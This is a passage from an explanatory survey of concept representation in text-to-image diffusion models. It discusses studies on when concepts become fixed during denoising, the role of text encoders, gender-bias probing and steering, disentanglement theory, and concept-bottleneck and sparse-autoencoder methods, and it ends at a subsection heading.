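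Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, turned this kind of test into a measurement. They begin with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step. They then use a vision-language model to check whether the person in the finished picture is old. *Concept insertion success* is the proportion of runs, across 100 different starting noises, that pass this check. They discard starting noises that produce the concept without the switch, and sometimes use negative guidance to keep the concept out of the neutral picture.

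They measure time with a number $\tau$, which falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. The crossing time $\tau_{50}$ is the lowest $\tau$ at which the switch still succeeds half the time, and $\tau_{70}$ is the same for 70 percent. A larger crossing time means that the concept has to enter earlier. The crossing times for accessories, such as glasses, show how the models differ:

| Model | $\tau_{50}$ | $\tau_{70}$ | Gap |
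|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

In SDXL, an accessory still has an even chance when 59 percent of the schedule is over, compared with 47 percent in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Accessories are also unusually flexible for SDXL, where physical traits have a $\tau_{50}$ of 0.69.

The study covered about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models, the other two being PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter early. Age and gender came in the middle and accessories later. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which are *rectified-flow* models trained to follow nearly straight paths from noise to image, generally fixed concepts earlier and more abruptly than the other three. Some of this difference may come from the schedules, since the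 same $\tau$ doesn't necessarily correspond to the same amount of noise in every model.

The broad order fits Kong and colleagues' account and Tinaz and colleagues' finding of scene layout at the first step, but the details fit less well. The colour questions were about a table, whose colour is hardly a high-level concept, though it fills a large area. A concept's crossing time also changed with its surroundings. In SDXL, a baby could be added to a playground later than to a bus stop, and hospital scrubs could be added to a hospital later than to a street. A horse had to be added to a living room unusually early. A horse is equally abstract indoors and in a field, so a fixed level for each concept can't explain these differences. The distance between the current picture and one that would suit the new prompt explains them better.

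The result for style seems to conflict with that of Tinaz and colleagues, whose style edits worked best in the middle of generation. But those edits lasted only one stage and were judged by a much lower standard. A new prompt applies until the end, and the vision-language model has to recognize the style in the finished picture. An edit in the middle can therefore have the largest effect on style and still come too late to make a photograph look like a painting.

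Sammani and colleagues also tried removing concepts by switching back to the neutral prompt. Removal usually stopped working much earlier in the run than insertion. They suggest this is because starting with a concept primes the model toward it. If concepts are distributions, another reason is that "a person" doesn't exclude old people, so the neutral prompt does little to make an old face younger. When they inserted two concepts together in Stable Diffusion 2.1, most pairs behaved much as each concept did alone, as the addition rule would suggest, but "female" and "sketch" could both be inserted later together than separately.

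Crossing times measure how a trained network resolves a conflict between the noisy image and the prompt. They do not show that the noisy image itself fixes a concept, because an ideal denoiser would respond to the prompt at any point in the run. Given the prompt "old person", it would always predict an average over pictures of old people, even if the noisy image strongly resembled a child. Real denoisers are rarely trained on such mismatches, because training prompts describe the images they come with, so late in the run their output depends mostly on the image and little on the prompt. Crossing times are also useful for editing. In one test, switching the prompt at $\tau_{50}$ preserved more of the original picture than two established editing methods did, and it also matched the requested change better.

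### A rival to the vector views, or another level of description

Much of the evidence for this view would be the same whichever vector view were true. Wang and colleagues emphasize that the subspaces in concept algebra follow from probability theory and don't depend on any architecture. Any network that had learned the right distributions would have them, including one whose activations stored "red" in the tangled form of code B. The addition rule is just as general. Success with either method shows that a model has learned how a concept changes the distribution of images, but not how its activations encode that concept.

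The vector views describe how the network computes these scores. A small shift $v$ in h-space changes the noise prediction by roughly $J v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the map from h-space to the denoiser's output. Since $J$ depends on the noisy image and the denoising step, one fixed $v$ can produce a different score difference for each face. A stored direction for smiling is therefore compatible with a smiling concept that varies from image to image, and may be how the network produces it.

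The views conflict only if someone claims that no stored vector exists. The smile vectors that worked on many faces are good evidence against that claim, but the claim remains plausible for details such as the colour of a dog's nose, where directions failed to transfer. Wang and colleagues left open how their subspaces relate to the U-Net's bottleneck, and noted that editing there would require much less computation. A direct test would check whether one bottleneck vector reproduces the score differences for a concept across many images and noise levels.

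Nearly all of these methods also introduce the concept through a prompt. The difference between two scores therefore includes the text encoder's effect, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the concept came from the denoiser.

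## The view that meaning comes from the text encoder

The denoiser in a text-to-image model receives the prompt only as vectors from a text encoder, which has usually been trained beforehand. The developers of Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF, another open image model, kept the encoder's weights fixed while training the rest of the model. On this view, most of what these models have learned about "red", "smiling" or "dog" is already in the encoder's vectors, and the denoiser mainly turns it into an image.

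How much of this meaning comes from language depends on the encoder. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so its vectors may already contain visual information. DeepFloyd uses T5, which learned from text alone.

If this view is right, a few ordinary words should be able to stand in for a concept, and before the first denoising step, the prompt's vectors should already specify which object is red. The denoiser should also add little about concepts the prompt doesn't mention, such as the gender of "a person".

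### Rewriting a concept as a mixture of words

CLIP's encoder has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, which are words, parts of words and names. Each has an embedding, the vector that the encoder takes as input. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, used this vocabulary to describe how Stable Diffusion represents a concept such as "painter". Their method, Conceptor, replaces the concept's name in the prompt with a *pseudo-token*, a weighted mixture of token embeddings:

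$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

It finds the weights as follows:

1. Generate 100 images from a prompt that names the concept.
2. Pass every embedding in the vocabulary through a small two-layer network, which outputs a weight for each token.
3. Add noise to one of the images and have the diffusion model predict that noise, with the weighted sum of all the embeddings, $w^*_N$, in place of the concept's name.
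4. Adjust the small network to reduce the error, and repeat.

A mixture of 50,000 tokens would explain very little, so Conceptor keeps only the 50 with the largest weights. A second term in the loss makes those 50 a good summary of the whole:

$$L = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2 + 0.001\,\big(1 - \cos(w^*, w^*_N)\big)$$

For example, if the largest tokens add up to (4, 3) and the rest add up to (0, 1), the full mixture is (4, 4). The cosine between (4, 3) and (4, 4) is 0.99, so the term in brackets is 0.01. The smaller tokens can stay in the mixture as long as they barely change its direction.

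For "painter", the tokens with large weights included "Monet", "Picasso", "Impressionism" and "brushes". To find out which tokens matter for a particular image, Chefer and colleagues removed them one at a time and regenerated the image from the same noise. They left a token out permanently if the result was nearly identical, as measured by CLIP. The tokens that remained were "twisted" and "gecko" for one picture of a snake, and "giraffe" and "cashmere" for one of a camel. In a picture of a construction crane, lowering the weight of "stork" changed the machine's shape, apparently because the bird called a crane had influenced it.

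A decomposition could look sensible and still leave out much of the concept. Chefer and colleagues therefore tested whether the pseudo-token could reproduce images it hadn't trained on. For each of 188 concepts, they generated two images from each of 100 new starting noises, one with the concept's name and one with the pseudo-token. The table gives the average CLIP similarity within these pairs and the FID, a distance between the statistics of two sets of images (lower means more alike).

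| Replacement for the concept's name | CLIP similarity | FID, all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor's mixture | 86.2 | 9.8 |
| Main components of U-Net activations (PCA) | 83.0 | 19.8 |
| A learned prompt of ordinary tokens (PEZ) | 79.1 | 18.2 |
| A caption from the model BLIP-2 | 78.7 | 23.7 |

The FID between the original training and test images, which differ only in their noise, is 7.1, so 9.8 is close to the best possible score. The mixtures were also fairly stable, with 72 to 80 percent of the ten strongest tokens shared by all three runs, which used different training sets and initializations.

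This is good evidence that a mixture of words is enough to call up most of a concept, but weaker evidence that the words contain the concept. Conceptor chooses tokens by how well the denoiser reconstructs pictures with them, so its mixtures describe the encoder and denoiser working together. A camel looks like a giraffe with a cashmere coat, and Chefer and colleagues themselves say that such links go beyond correlations in text.

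The tokens don't keep fixed meanings either. On its own, "link" produced the video-game character of that name, but in the mixture for "bridge" it added a solid connection between the two sides of the picture. A list of 50 familiar words is therefore harder to interpret than it looks, although in a survey with 160 responses, 70 percent preferred Conceptor's list to the two text-based alternatives.

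### Where in the picture a word acts

Cross-attention shows more directly how words influence the image. The attention weights for "monkey" at all image positions form a map of where the denoiser uses that word's vector.

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) enlarged each of these maps from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to the size of the image, then added them up over all layers, denoising steps and *heads*, the parallel attention calculations within a layer. To get an outline, they kept the pixels with at least 40 percent of the sum's highest value.

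They compared these outlines with hand-drawn ones for the nouns in 100 generated images. The average intersection over union was 64.8 percent for common object categories, compared with 20.4 percent for an outline that covers the whole picture. The 64.8 percent average fell only to 60.8 percent when they swapped nouns between prompts at random to produce unlikely scenes. The maps for adjectives spread far beyond the nouns they described, and changing only the adjective changed the whole image, even when they held the layout fixed.

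Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, call the maps very noisy and of limited use when the model fails to draw the concept. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects the heads most relevant to a concept instead of averaging over all of them.

Even a perfect map would not show where the concept comes from. A denoiser that had learned everything about dogs from images, and used the vector for "dog" only as a label to retrieve what it had learned, would produce the same map as one that got the concept from the vector.

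### Concept vectors inside a diffusion transformer

In newer models, the boundary between text and image processing is less clear. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have joint attention layers, which update the prompt tokens as well as the image patches, so by the middle of the network the vector for "dog" is no longer the one the text encoder produced.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) used these layers to locate concepts in FLUX.1 Schnell. A user lists single words, such as "cat" and "sky", and T5 encodes each one. The denoiser processes these concept vectors alongside the prompt and the image, using the same weights as for the prompt tokens. The concept vectors receive information from the image patches and from one another but pass none to the patches or the prompt, so the added words don't alter the picture.

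An attention layer outputs a vector $o_x$ for each image patch and a vector $o_c$ for each concept. The map comes from their dot products:

$$\phi(o_x, o_c) = \text{softmax}(o_x o_c^{\top})$$

This measures how far each patch's output extends along each concept's output, then uses a softmax to turn each patch's results into shares that add up to 1. Suppose "cat" has the output (1, 0) and "sky" has (0, 1). A patch with the output (3, 1) has dot products of 3 and 1, which give "cat" a share of 0.88. A patch with (1, 2) gives "sky" a share of 0.73. The model has 18 joint layers that keep text and image in separate streams, and the final map averages the shares over the last 10 of them.

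The test used real photographs, with noise added up to about the middle of the schedule. For the first two columns, Helbling and colleagues assumed the object's class was known and compared it with fixed background words such as "grass". The figures are average intersection over union, in percent. DINO is an image model trained without text.

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class per image | PascalVOC, several classes |
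|---|---|---|---|
| Summed cross-attention maps, SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Cross-attention, FLUX.1 Schnell | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| Attention maps, DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| ConceptAttention, FLUX.1 Schnell | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

Both FLUX.1 rows use the same network, so the gain comes from comparing attention outputs instead of attention weights. The gain is largest when the method has to distinguish several classes.

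A word's vector points to the right part of a photograph, but this only partly supports the text view, because the denoiser also shapes that vector. When Helbling and colleagues stopped the concept vectors from receiving information from the image or from one another, the score on ImageNet-Segmentation fell from 71.0 to 35.7. The score was 34.9 when the vectors received information only from one another, and 62.0 when they received it only from the image. The vectors from T5 therefore locate objects well only after they have taken in information from the image.

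### Images from the encoder's intermediate layers

The most persuasive evidence for the view comes from Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*. A text encoder is a stack of layers, and the denoiser normally receives the output of the last one. Toker and colleagues stopped after an earlier layer $l$, applied the encoder's final normalization to its output $h^l$, and generated an image from the result:

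$$I = \text{Diff}\big(\text{ln}_f(h^l)\big)$$

The denoiser stays the same throughout, so any change from one image to the next comes from the additional text layers. The study generated images from every fourth layer of two text encoders, the version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the T5 in DeepFloyd, using four starting noises per prompt. People and GPT-4V then answered questions about what each image showed.

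In DeepFloyd, prompts for a single object began to work between layers 4 and 16, prompts for an object with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and prompts for two objects with different colours between layers 20 and 24. Earlier layers often produced the right parts but combined them wrongly. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts". For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud.

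Common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8, while less common ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. In T5, the images of a rare animal showed first some animal, then a mammal, then the right species. In CLIP, the first recognizable image was usually already close to the right species. Celebrities' faces became recognizable only in the final layers.

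The two encoders also handled grammar differently. In prompts where the noun higher in the sentence structure came second, as "bed" does in "a dog bed", that noun emerged first with T5 in 52 percent of cases and the other noun in 36 percent. With CLIP, the noun mentioned first usually emerged first regardless of its grammatical role, in 55 percent of cases against 28 percent for the other noun. These figures are approximate because each group had only 40 prompts.

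Some failures also began in the encoder. In about 80 percent of the failures on fairly simple prompts, an earlier layer had produced a correct image. With "A green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced a green cat and a blue rocket in separate images, but the last layer failed to combine them. With "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase.

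The text encoder clearly does some of the work of combining concepts, because the denoiser needs the later text layers to place a cake on a cloud. How early the encoder does this is harder to establish. The denoiser was trained only on outputs from the last layer, so an earlier layer might already encode the relation in a format that the denoiser can't use. Like a probe, Diffusion Lens shows when a concept becomes readable to one particular decoder, in this case the denoiser. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) adds that the method doesn't separate the contributions of a layer's parts.

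### Attributes the prompt leaves open

All of this evidence concerns things the prompt mentions. The view accounts less well for everything else in the picture. A text encoder with fixed weights turns "a photo of a person" into the same vectors every time. If one run produces a man and the next a woman, the text can't explain the difference, which must come from the starting noise and how the denoiser processes it.

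Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the layers where such choices can be detected. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated images from prompts that left an attribute unspecified. A separate classifier then labelled the finished images, for example as showing a man or a woman. For every layer and denoising step, they averaged the activations over all image positions and trained a linear probe to predict the label from these averages.

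The probes were generally more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and most accurate around the middle of the U-Net. They were less accurate in the first steps, when the picture had barely formed. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the noise contains scattered cues, such as a hairstyle in one place and a hint of lipstick in another, and that self-attention spreads these cues until the whole face is consistent.

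Next they steered the model with the probe's weight vector, which points from one class toward the other. They added it after the two to four self-attention layers with the best probes, from step 15 onward, and only in the pass with the prompt. For each batch of images, they picked the target class at random with equal probability. They did not steer when the target was "adult" or "white", which the model already produced most of the time.

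The measure of bias was *fairness discrepancy*, the straight-line distance between the proportions in the generated images and the desired proportions. With two genders and an even split as the goal, 90 percent men gives a distance of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.57$, close to the unsteered model's score of 0.564. Steering lowered the gender score to 0.087, equivalent to a split of about 56 to 44. The age score fell from 0.752 to 0.133 and the race score from 0.558 to 0.266, while the measure of image quality changed little.

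Other methods did better on some of these scores. DiffLens, which steers features from a sparse autoencoder at the middle of the U-Net, reached 0.046 for gender and 0.049 for age, but did worse on race, at 0.401. The balance comes from the random draw, which the steering only carries out, so a low score doesn't mean that the model has become impartial.

Zaleska and colleagues compared the two kinds of attention by steering the same blocks after one kind or the other. They also fine-tuned each kind separately, using pictures generated from prompts such as "a face of a young doctor" but captioned "a face of a doctor". The table gives the fairness discrepancy. Its steering rows come from a separate comparison, so they differ from the main results, most of all for age (0.273 in the table, 0.133 in the main results).

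| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering works much better after self-attention for all three attributes, but fine-tuning works better on self-attention only for gender. For age, fine-tuning left the model slightly more biased than before.

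Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention is "the true locus of these decisions", but the steering results don't quite establish this. In Stable Diffusion's transformer blocks, self-attention comes before cross-attention, and each adds its output to the same running activations, so a vector added after either one reaches the rest of the network in much the same way. Steering may therefore work better after self-attention only because the probes learned a better direction there.

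Cross-attention outputs a mixture of value vectors computed from the prompt. With a fixed prompt, these vectors are the same in every run, so the output can differ between an image of a man and an image of a woman only through the weights in the mixture. Self-attention mixes values computed from the image, so the values themselves can differ too. To test whether self-attention makes scattered cues agree, an experimenter would have to stop image positions from exchanging information and see whether the features of a face still matched.

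The results on larger models show that selecting layers is useful, but they don't show that steering self-attention works better than steering cross-attention. In SDXL, the prompt "a photo of the USA president" usually gives Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Steering the 20 best of 70 self-attention layers toward Obama succeeded in 83 of 100 images. Steering 20 random ones succeeded in 51, and steering all 70 succeeded in 91 but changed the rest of the picture much more. This experiment didn't include cross-attention.

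### Whether stated attributes use a different mechanism

Zaleska and colleagues also claim that a model fills in unstated attributes by a different mechanism from the one it uses for stated attributes. If so, the text view could hold for everything in the prompt and fail only for unstated attributes.

Their evidence is that a linear probe can tell the two cases apart. They compared activations from runs where "a photo of a person" happened to produce a man with activations from "a photo of a man", and did the same for seven other attributes. Chance accuracy is 50 percent, and the probes ranged from 57 percent for "sad" to 89 percent for "younger", with 62 percent for "man" and 71 percent for "woman".

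Adding a word to the prompt changes the vectors that every cross-attention layer receives, so it should leave some trace in the activations whatever the mechanism. The pictures may differ too, since "a photo of a man" might produce more stereotypical men. Telling two sets of activations apart is much easier than showing that the network processed the two prompts in different ways.

Two of their other results suggest that the mechanisms overlap. They also trained gender probes on prompts that state the gender, and they say self-attention generally did better in a comparison that included prompts with and without a stated gender. If self-attention does better even when the word "woman" is in the prompt, its lead isn't evidence of a special mechanism for unstated choices.

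The second result is more informative. Zaleska and colleagues trained probes on prompts that state the gender, then used the probes' directions to steer images from prompts that leave it open. The fairness discrepancy was 0.087, compared with 0.089 for directions learned from open prompts. The 0.087 and the image-quality score reported with it are identical to their main result for gender, so that result seems to come from stated-gender probes. Directions from open prompts did keep the steered images more similar to the originals (0.883 against 0.850 in CLIP similarity). Still, directions learned from stated gender did about as well on fairness, so the denoiser probably encodes stated and unstated gender in much the same way.

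This is a problem for the text view because it means the denoiser has its own representation of gender, which the prompt can set but doesn't have to. The smile and age directions that Kwon and colleagues and Haas and colleagues found in h-space support the same conclusion, since some of those models had no text input. The language-model readout that Yamamoto and colleagues built also works for questions about details not specified in the prompt.

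### How the prompt changes the odds

The text still strongly influences attributes it doesn't state. For example, it can make one gender much more likely, though it can't determine which gender a particular run will produce.

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) took image captions containing "person" or "people" and made a masculine and a feminine version of each by changing that word. They generated images from all three versions with the same starting noise, then measured how similar the neutral version was to each gendered version, both in the text embeddings and in the final latents. The table gives cosine similarities for one set of 418 captions.

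| Model | Text embedding, neutral and masculine | Text embedding, neutral and feminine | Latent, neutral and masculine | Latent, neutral and feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.931 | 0.909 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.782 | 0.755 |

In all three models, the neutral prompt was closer to the masculine one than to the feminine one before denoising began. The gendered word also affected the rest of the scene. Objects named in the prompt appeared about equally often with men and women, but objects the model added, such as a particular musical instrument, appeared at different rates.

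Zawar and colleagues found similar associations for occupations in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They estimated how much information a word gives about an image by measuring how much the word changes the denoiser's noise prediction, then calculated how much of that information two words share. On a scale from 0 to 1, "doctor" shared 0.871 with "male" and 0.090 with "female", while "babysitter" shared 0.240 with "male" and 0.531 with "female". Because the calculation uses the denoiser's predictions, it doesn't establish whether the association was already in the text vectors. It also depends on word probabilities from a separate language model, BERT, which may have its own biases.

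The prompt can also override what the model is most likely to draw. In an example from Zaleska and colleagues, SANA, a diffusion transformer, drew a man when prompted with a description of a doctor writing notes. When they gave the prompt "a photo of a woman" to a single cross-attention layer and the original prompt to the others, SANA drew the doctor as a woman.

Wu and colleagues' figures suggest that the bias comes from the denoiser as well as the text encoder. Between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which use different text encoders, the gap between the masculine and feminine similarities shrank from 0.022 to 0.002 in the text embeddings, but only from 0.028 to 0.023 in the latents. If the denoiser only reproduced bias from the text, the gap in the latents should have shrunk along with the gap in the embeddings. The comparison isn't conclusive, because cosine similarities from two encoders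 aren't on the same scale, and the denoiser may have learned to respond strongly to a very small difference. Even then, it would have learned that response from its own training images.

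## The view that explicit concepts must be built in

The denoising loss doesn't stop a model from learning a concept of "doctor" that includes being male. Researchers who think explicit concepts must be built in expect such mismatches. Many internal codes can predict noise equally well, so the one a network learns may divide up images differently from the way people do. Searching that code afterwards for "smiling" may turn up something close, but this isn't guaranteed. These researchers therefore want designers to train models to match human concepts.

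### Why images alone don't settle the concepts

The theoretical case for this view comes from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). A *disentangled* representation has a separate variable for each independent factor behind the images, such as pose or lighting. The paper proves that no method can reliably learn one from images alone without assumptions about both the model and the data.

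Two factors are enough to see why. Suppose every face has a smile value $z_1$ and an age value $z_2$, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Rotate the plane of these values by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

Pairs of independent standard normal values form a round cloud of points that looks the same after a rotation, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal.

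Any generator that draws faces from $z_1$ and $z_2$ has an equivalent that starts from $u_1$ and $u_2$, undoes the rotation and draws the same face. Both generators produce every face with the same probability, but neither $u_1$ nor $u_2$ represents smiling or age. A face with $z = (1, 1)$ has $u = (1.41, 0)$, and raising its smile value by 1 changes both $u$ values, to $(2.12, -0.71)$. Someone who sees only the faces can't tell which generator made them. A method that recovers $z$ would therefore be wrong if the second generator had made the faces, and a method that recovers $u$ would be wrong if the first had.

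The proof extends this to any independent factors that have a probability density. It converts each factor to its percentile, then to the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. It then applies a rotation or reflection that mixes every variable with every other, and reverses the two conversions. Infinitely many rotations and reflections do this, and each produces new variables with the same distribution as the old ones.

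A rotation mixes the concepts, but a linear probe can still recover them. In the example, $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt 2$ gives back the smile value exactly, so smiling is still explicit by the linear standard. With other twins, a linear probe fails. If the angle of rotation grows with a point's distance from the centre, the cloud stays round, but the smile axis becomes a spiral and a linear probe can't recover the smile value. The images don't rule this out either. If Kwon and colleagues and Haas and colleagues found usable directions in models trained without labels, the architecture or the training procedure must have favoured them. Locatello and colleagues accept that such preferences, called *inductive biases*, may be enough in practice.

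The theorem also doesn't specify when the extra information must be supplied. Haas and colleagues used labels to find the smile direction in a network that was already trained, which can work if the network's internal representation is not too tangled. Text-to-image models learn from captions as well as images, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

To see how well inductive biases work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator that compresses each image into a few variables. They compared six disentangling methods on seven mostly synthetic data sets where they knew the true factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in the scores. Method and settings together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled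 Representations* (2020), they report finding no way to tell good training runs from bad ones without labels. Because the study tested only autoencoders with ten variables each, it suggests that diffusion models could have the same problems but doesn't show that they do.

### A separate code without names

The lightest design gives meaning its own place in the model and leaves open what goes there. In *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021), an encoder network turns an image $x_0$ into a vector $z_{\text{sem}}$ of 512 numbers, the semantic code. The denoiser, a U-Net, receives this vector at every step and uses it to rescale the activations throughout the network. Both networks learn together from the ordinary denoising loss:

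$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, z_{\text{sem}})\rVert^2\right], \qquad z_{\text{sem}} = \text{Enc}_\phi(x_0)$$

The encoder receives the clean image, so it can lower the loss by passing on whatever helps the denoiser most. Its output is only 512 numbers, too few to describe every hair, so the starting noise $x_T$ has to supply the remaining detail. Running the deterministic sampler backwards from a given photograph recovers this noise.

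Preechakul and colleagues trained the model on photographs of faces and tested it on 30,000 faces from another collection. With the semantic code and the recovered noise, the reconstructions had a perceptual distance of 0.011 from the originals, where 0 means identical. With the same code and random noise, the distance was 0.073. A GAN with a code of the same size had a distance of 0.168. New noise changed details of the hair and skin but not the person's overall appearance. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) shows a similar result in brain scans from a healthy person and a patient with Alzheimer's disease, where the overall shape of the brain stayed the same across different random noises.

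Many familiar concepts were explicit in the semantic code, although the model was trained without labels. Linear classifiers trained on the code for 40 facial attributes had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.891 for the GAN's code. AUROC is the probability that a random face with the attribute scores higher than a random face without it. Moving the code along a classifier's weight vector changed age, gender, smiling or the waviness of the hair. The comparison was with a GAN, so it doesn't show that the extra encoder makes concepts more explicit than they are in an ordinary denoiser's activations.

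The individual numbers in the code still have no assigned meaning. The denoiser's layers receive the code through a linear map, which could compensate for any rotation of its 512 numbers, so the loss does not favor encoding smiling in a single number. A researcher needs labels after training to find how the code represents smiling, as in h-space.

### Named variables inside the generator

A *concept bottleneck* assigns the names in advance. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, divide a generator into the part before the bottleneck, the bottleneck layer itself, and the part after it. The layer has to encode concepts that people understand, and the rest of the generator works from its output. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* adds two terms to the usual loss, which in outline gives

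$$L = L_{\text{generator}} + \lambda_c\,L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_o\,L_{\text{orthogonality}}$$

The concept loss trains the named variables to match concept labels. This prevents them from rotating freely, at least for the concepts on the list, because if smiling were mixed with age, the "smiling" variable would no longer match its labels. The orthogonality loss discourages overlap within the layer. Ismail and colleagues applied the design to GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models.

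A variable can agree with its labels and still carry other information, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose the "smiling" variable is a probability and takes the value 0.9 for smiling men and 0.8 for smiling women. A cut-off of 0.5 classifies all these faces correctly, but later layers can use the difference to tell men from women. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss is 0.105 at 0.9 and 0.223 at 0.8. If half of the smiling faces are women, encoding gender this way raises the average loss per smiling face by 0.059, compared with giving them all 0.9. Training will still produce this encoding if the gender information lowers the rest of the loss by more than that. A user who then raises "smiling" from 0.8 to 0.9 may get a more masculine face.

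The orthogonality loss is only a partial answer, because perpendicular vectors can still affect the same property. Haas and colleagues' projected glasses direction, for example, still affected hats. In a diffusion model, information can also bypass the bottleneck through the noisy image. Late in a run, that image already shows whether the face is smiling, so changing the "smiling" variable may do as little as changing the prompt. High accuracy on the labels doesn't rule out either problem. A better test for leakage would check whether an unlisted attribute, such as gender, can be predicted more accurately from the named variables than from the true labels alone.

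In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) also object that earlier designs require training a generator from scratch and labelling real images by hand. They propose two less demanding methods that make a generator interpretable after its main training, which weakens the claim that concepts have to be part of the original training. But the bottleneck then has to work with a code that the generator has already learned, including any concepts that the code has merged.

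### CASL: naming the features of an autoencoder

Two designs from 2026 leave the diffusion model unchanged and put the human concepts into a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a standard SAE trained on h-space activations. Its diffusion models generate faces, churches or dogs, and none takes a prompt. The SAE has 65,536 features by default, 128 for each of the 512 numbers in a grid cell.

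The second stage freezes the SAE and trains a linear map for each concept, from feature strengths $z$ to a shift in the activations:

$$\Delta h = W z + b$$

The training loss is close to the one Kwon and colleagues used, so it uses CLIP to compare each shift with a pair of texts, such as "face" and "smiling face". Each concept needs 1,000 photographs. He and colleagues call this supervised alignment, but the supervision comes from CLIP's representation of a smile rather than from human labels on the photographs.

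To test a concept, they select the feature with the largest weights in $W$, multiply its strength by a chosen amount, and pass only that feature through $W$ to get the shift. They measure the result with the *editing precision ratio*, or EPR:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\text{average change in the target attribute's score}}{\text{average change in the other attributes' scores}}$$

The scores come from a classifier trained on 40 facial attributes. If an edit changes the smile score by 4 and the others by 1 on average, the EPR is 4. The formula does not account for the sign of each change, so an edit that removed a smile could have as high an EPR as one that added it.

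With the ResNet18 classifier, CASL had the highest EPR of six methods for all five attributes tested: smiling, big nose, young, beards and blond hair. He and colleagues then repeated the measurement with three other classifiers. The table gives the results for smiling. Asyrp is Kwon and colleagues' method, and SwiftEdit is a fast text-guided editor.

| Classifier | Asyrp | SwiftEdit | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
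| ResNet18 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.49 | 4.52 | 3.24 |
| VGG16 | 3.74 | 4.68 | 3.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.37 |

CASL ranks first for "smiling", "young" and "beards" only when ResNet18 is the classifier. With VGG16, photographs passed through the model unedited scored 0.907 for "big nose", slightly more than CASL's 0.902. He and colleagues advise caution with the measure and recommend comparing scores only within one classifier. Each comparison used just 32 images. Better evidence for CASL is that it preserved identity well in several edits. After a smile edit, a face-recognition model rated the similarity between the original and edited faces at 0.57 for CASL, 0.24 for Asyrp and 0.36 for SwiftEdit.

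Even a precise edit wouldn't show that the selected feature represents smiling. The shift points along a column of $W$ trained to produce smiles, not along the feature's own direction in the SAE. The feature determines only where the shift applies and how strong it is, so a feature that was active on every face might work nearly as well.

He and colleagues tested the features more directly by training linear classifiers on them to predict each concept, with chance accuracy at 50 percent.

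| Concept | One feature | Four features | Sixteen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67% | 85% | 99% |
| Big nose | 68% | 74% | 82% |
| Young | 66% | 76% | 86% |
| No beard | 76% | 85% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 68% | 84% | 94% |

The best single feature for smiling misclassifies a third of the faces, so calling it "the smile feature" overstates how well it tracks smiling. Sixteen features together contain nearly all the information needed to classify the faces. Yet when He and colleagues steered with more features, the EPR fell. It seems that detecting a concept accurately requires many features, even though steering with just one is the best way to change it without side effects.

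### Supervised autoencoders: a fixed block for each concept

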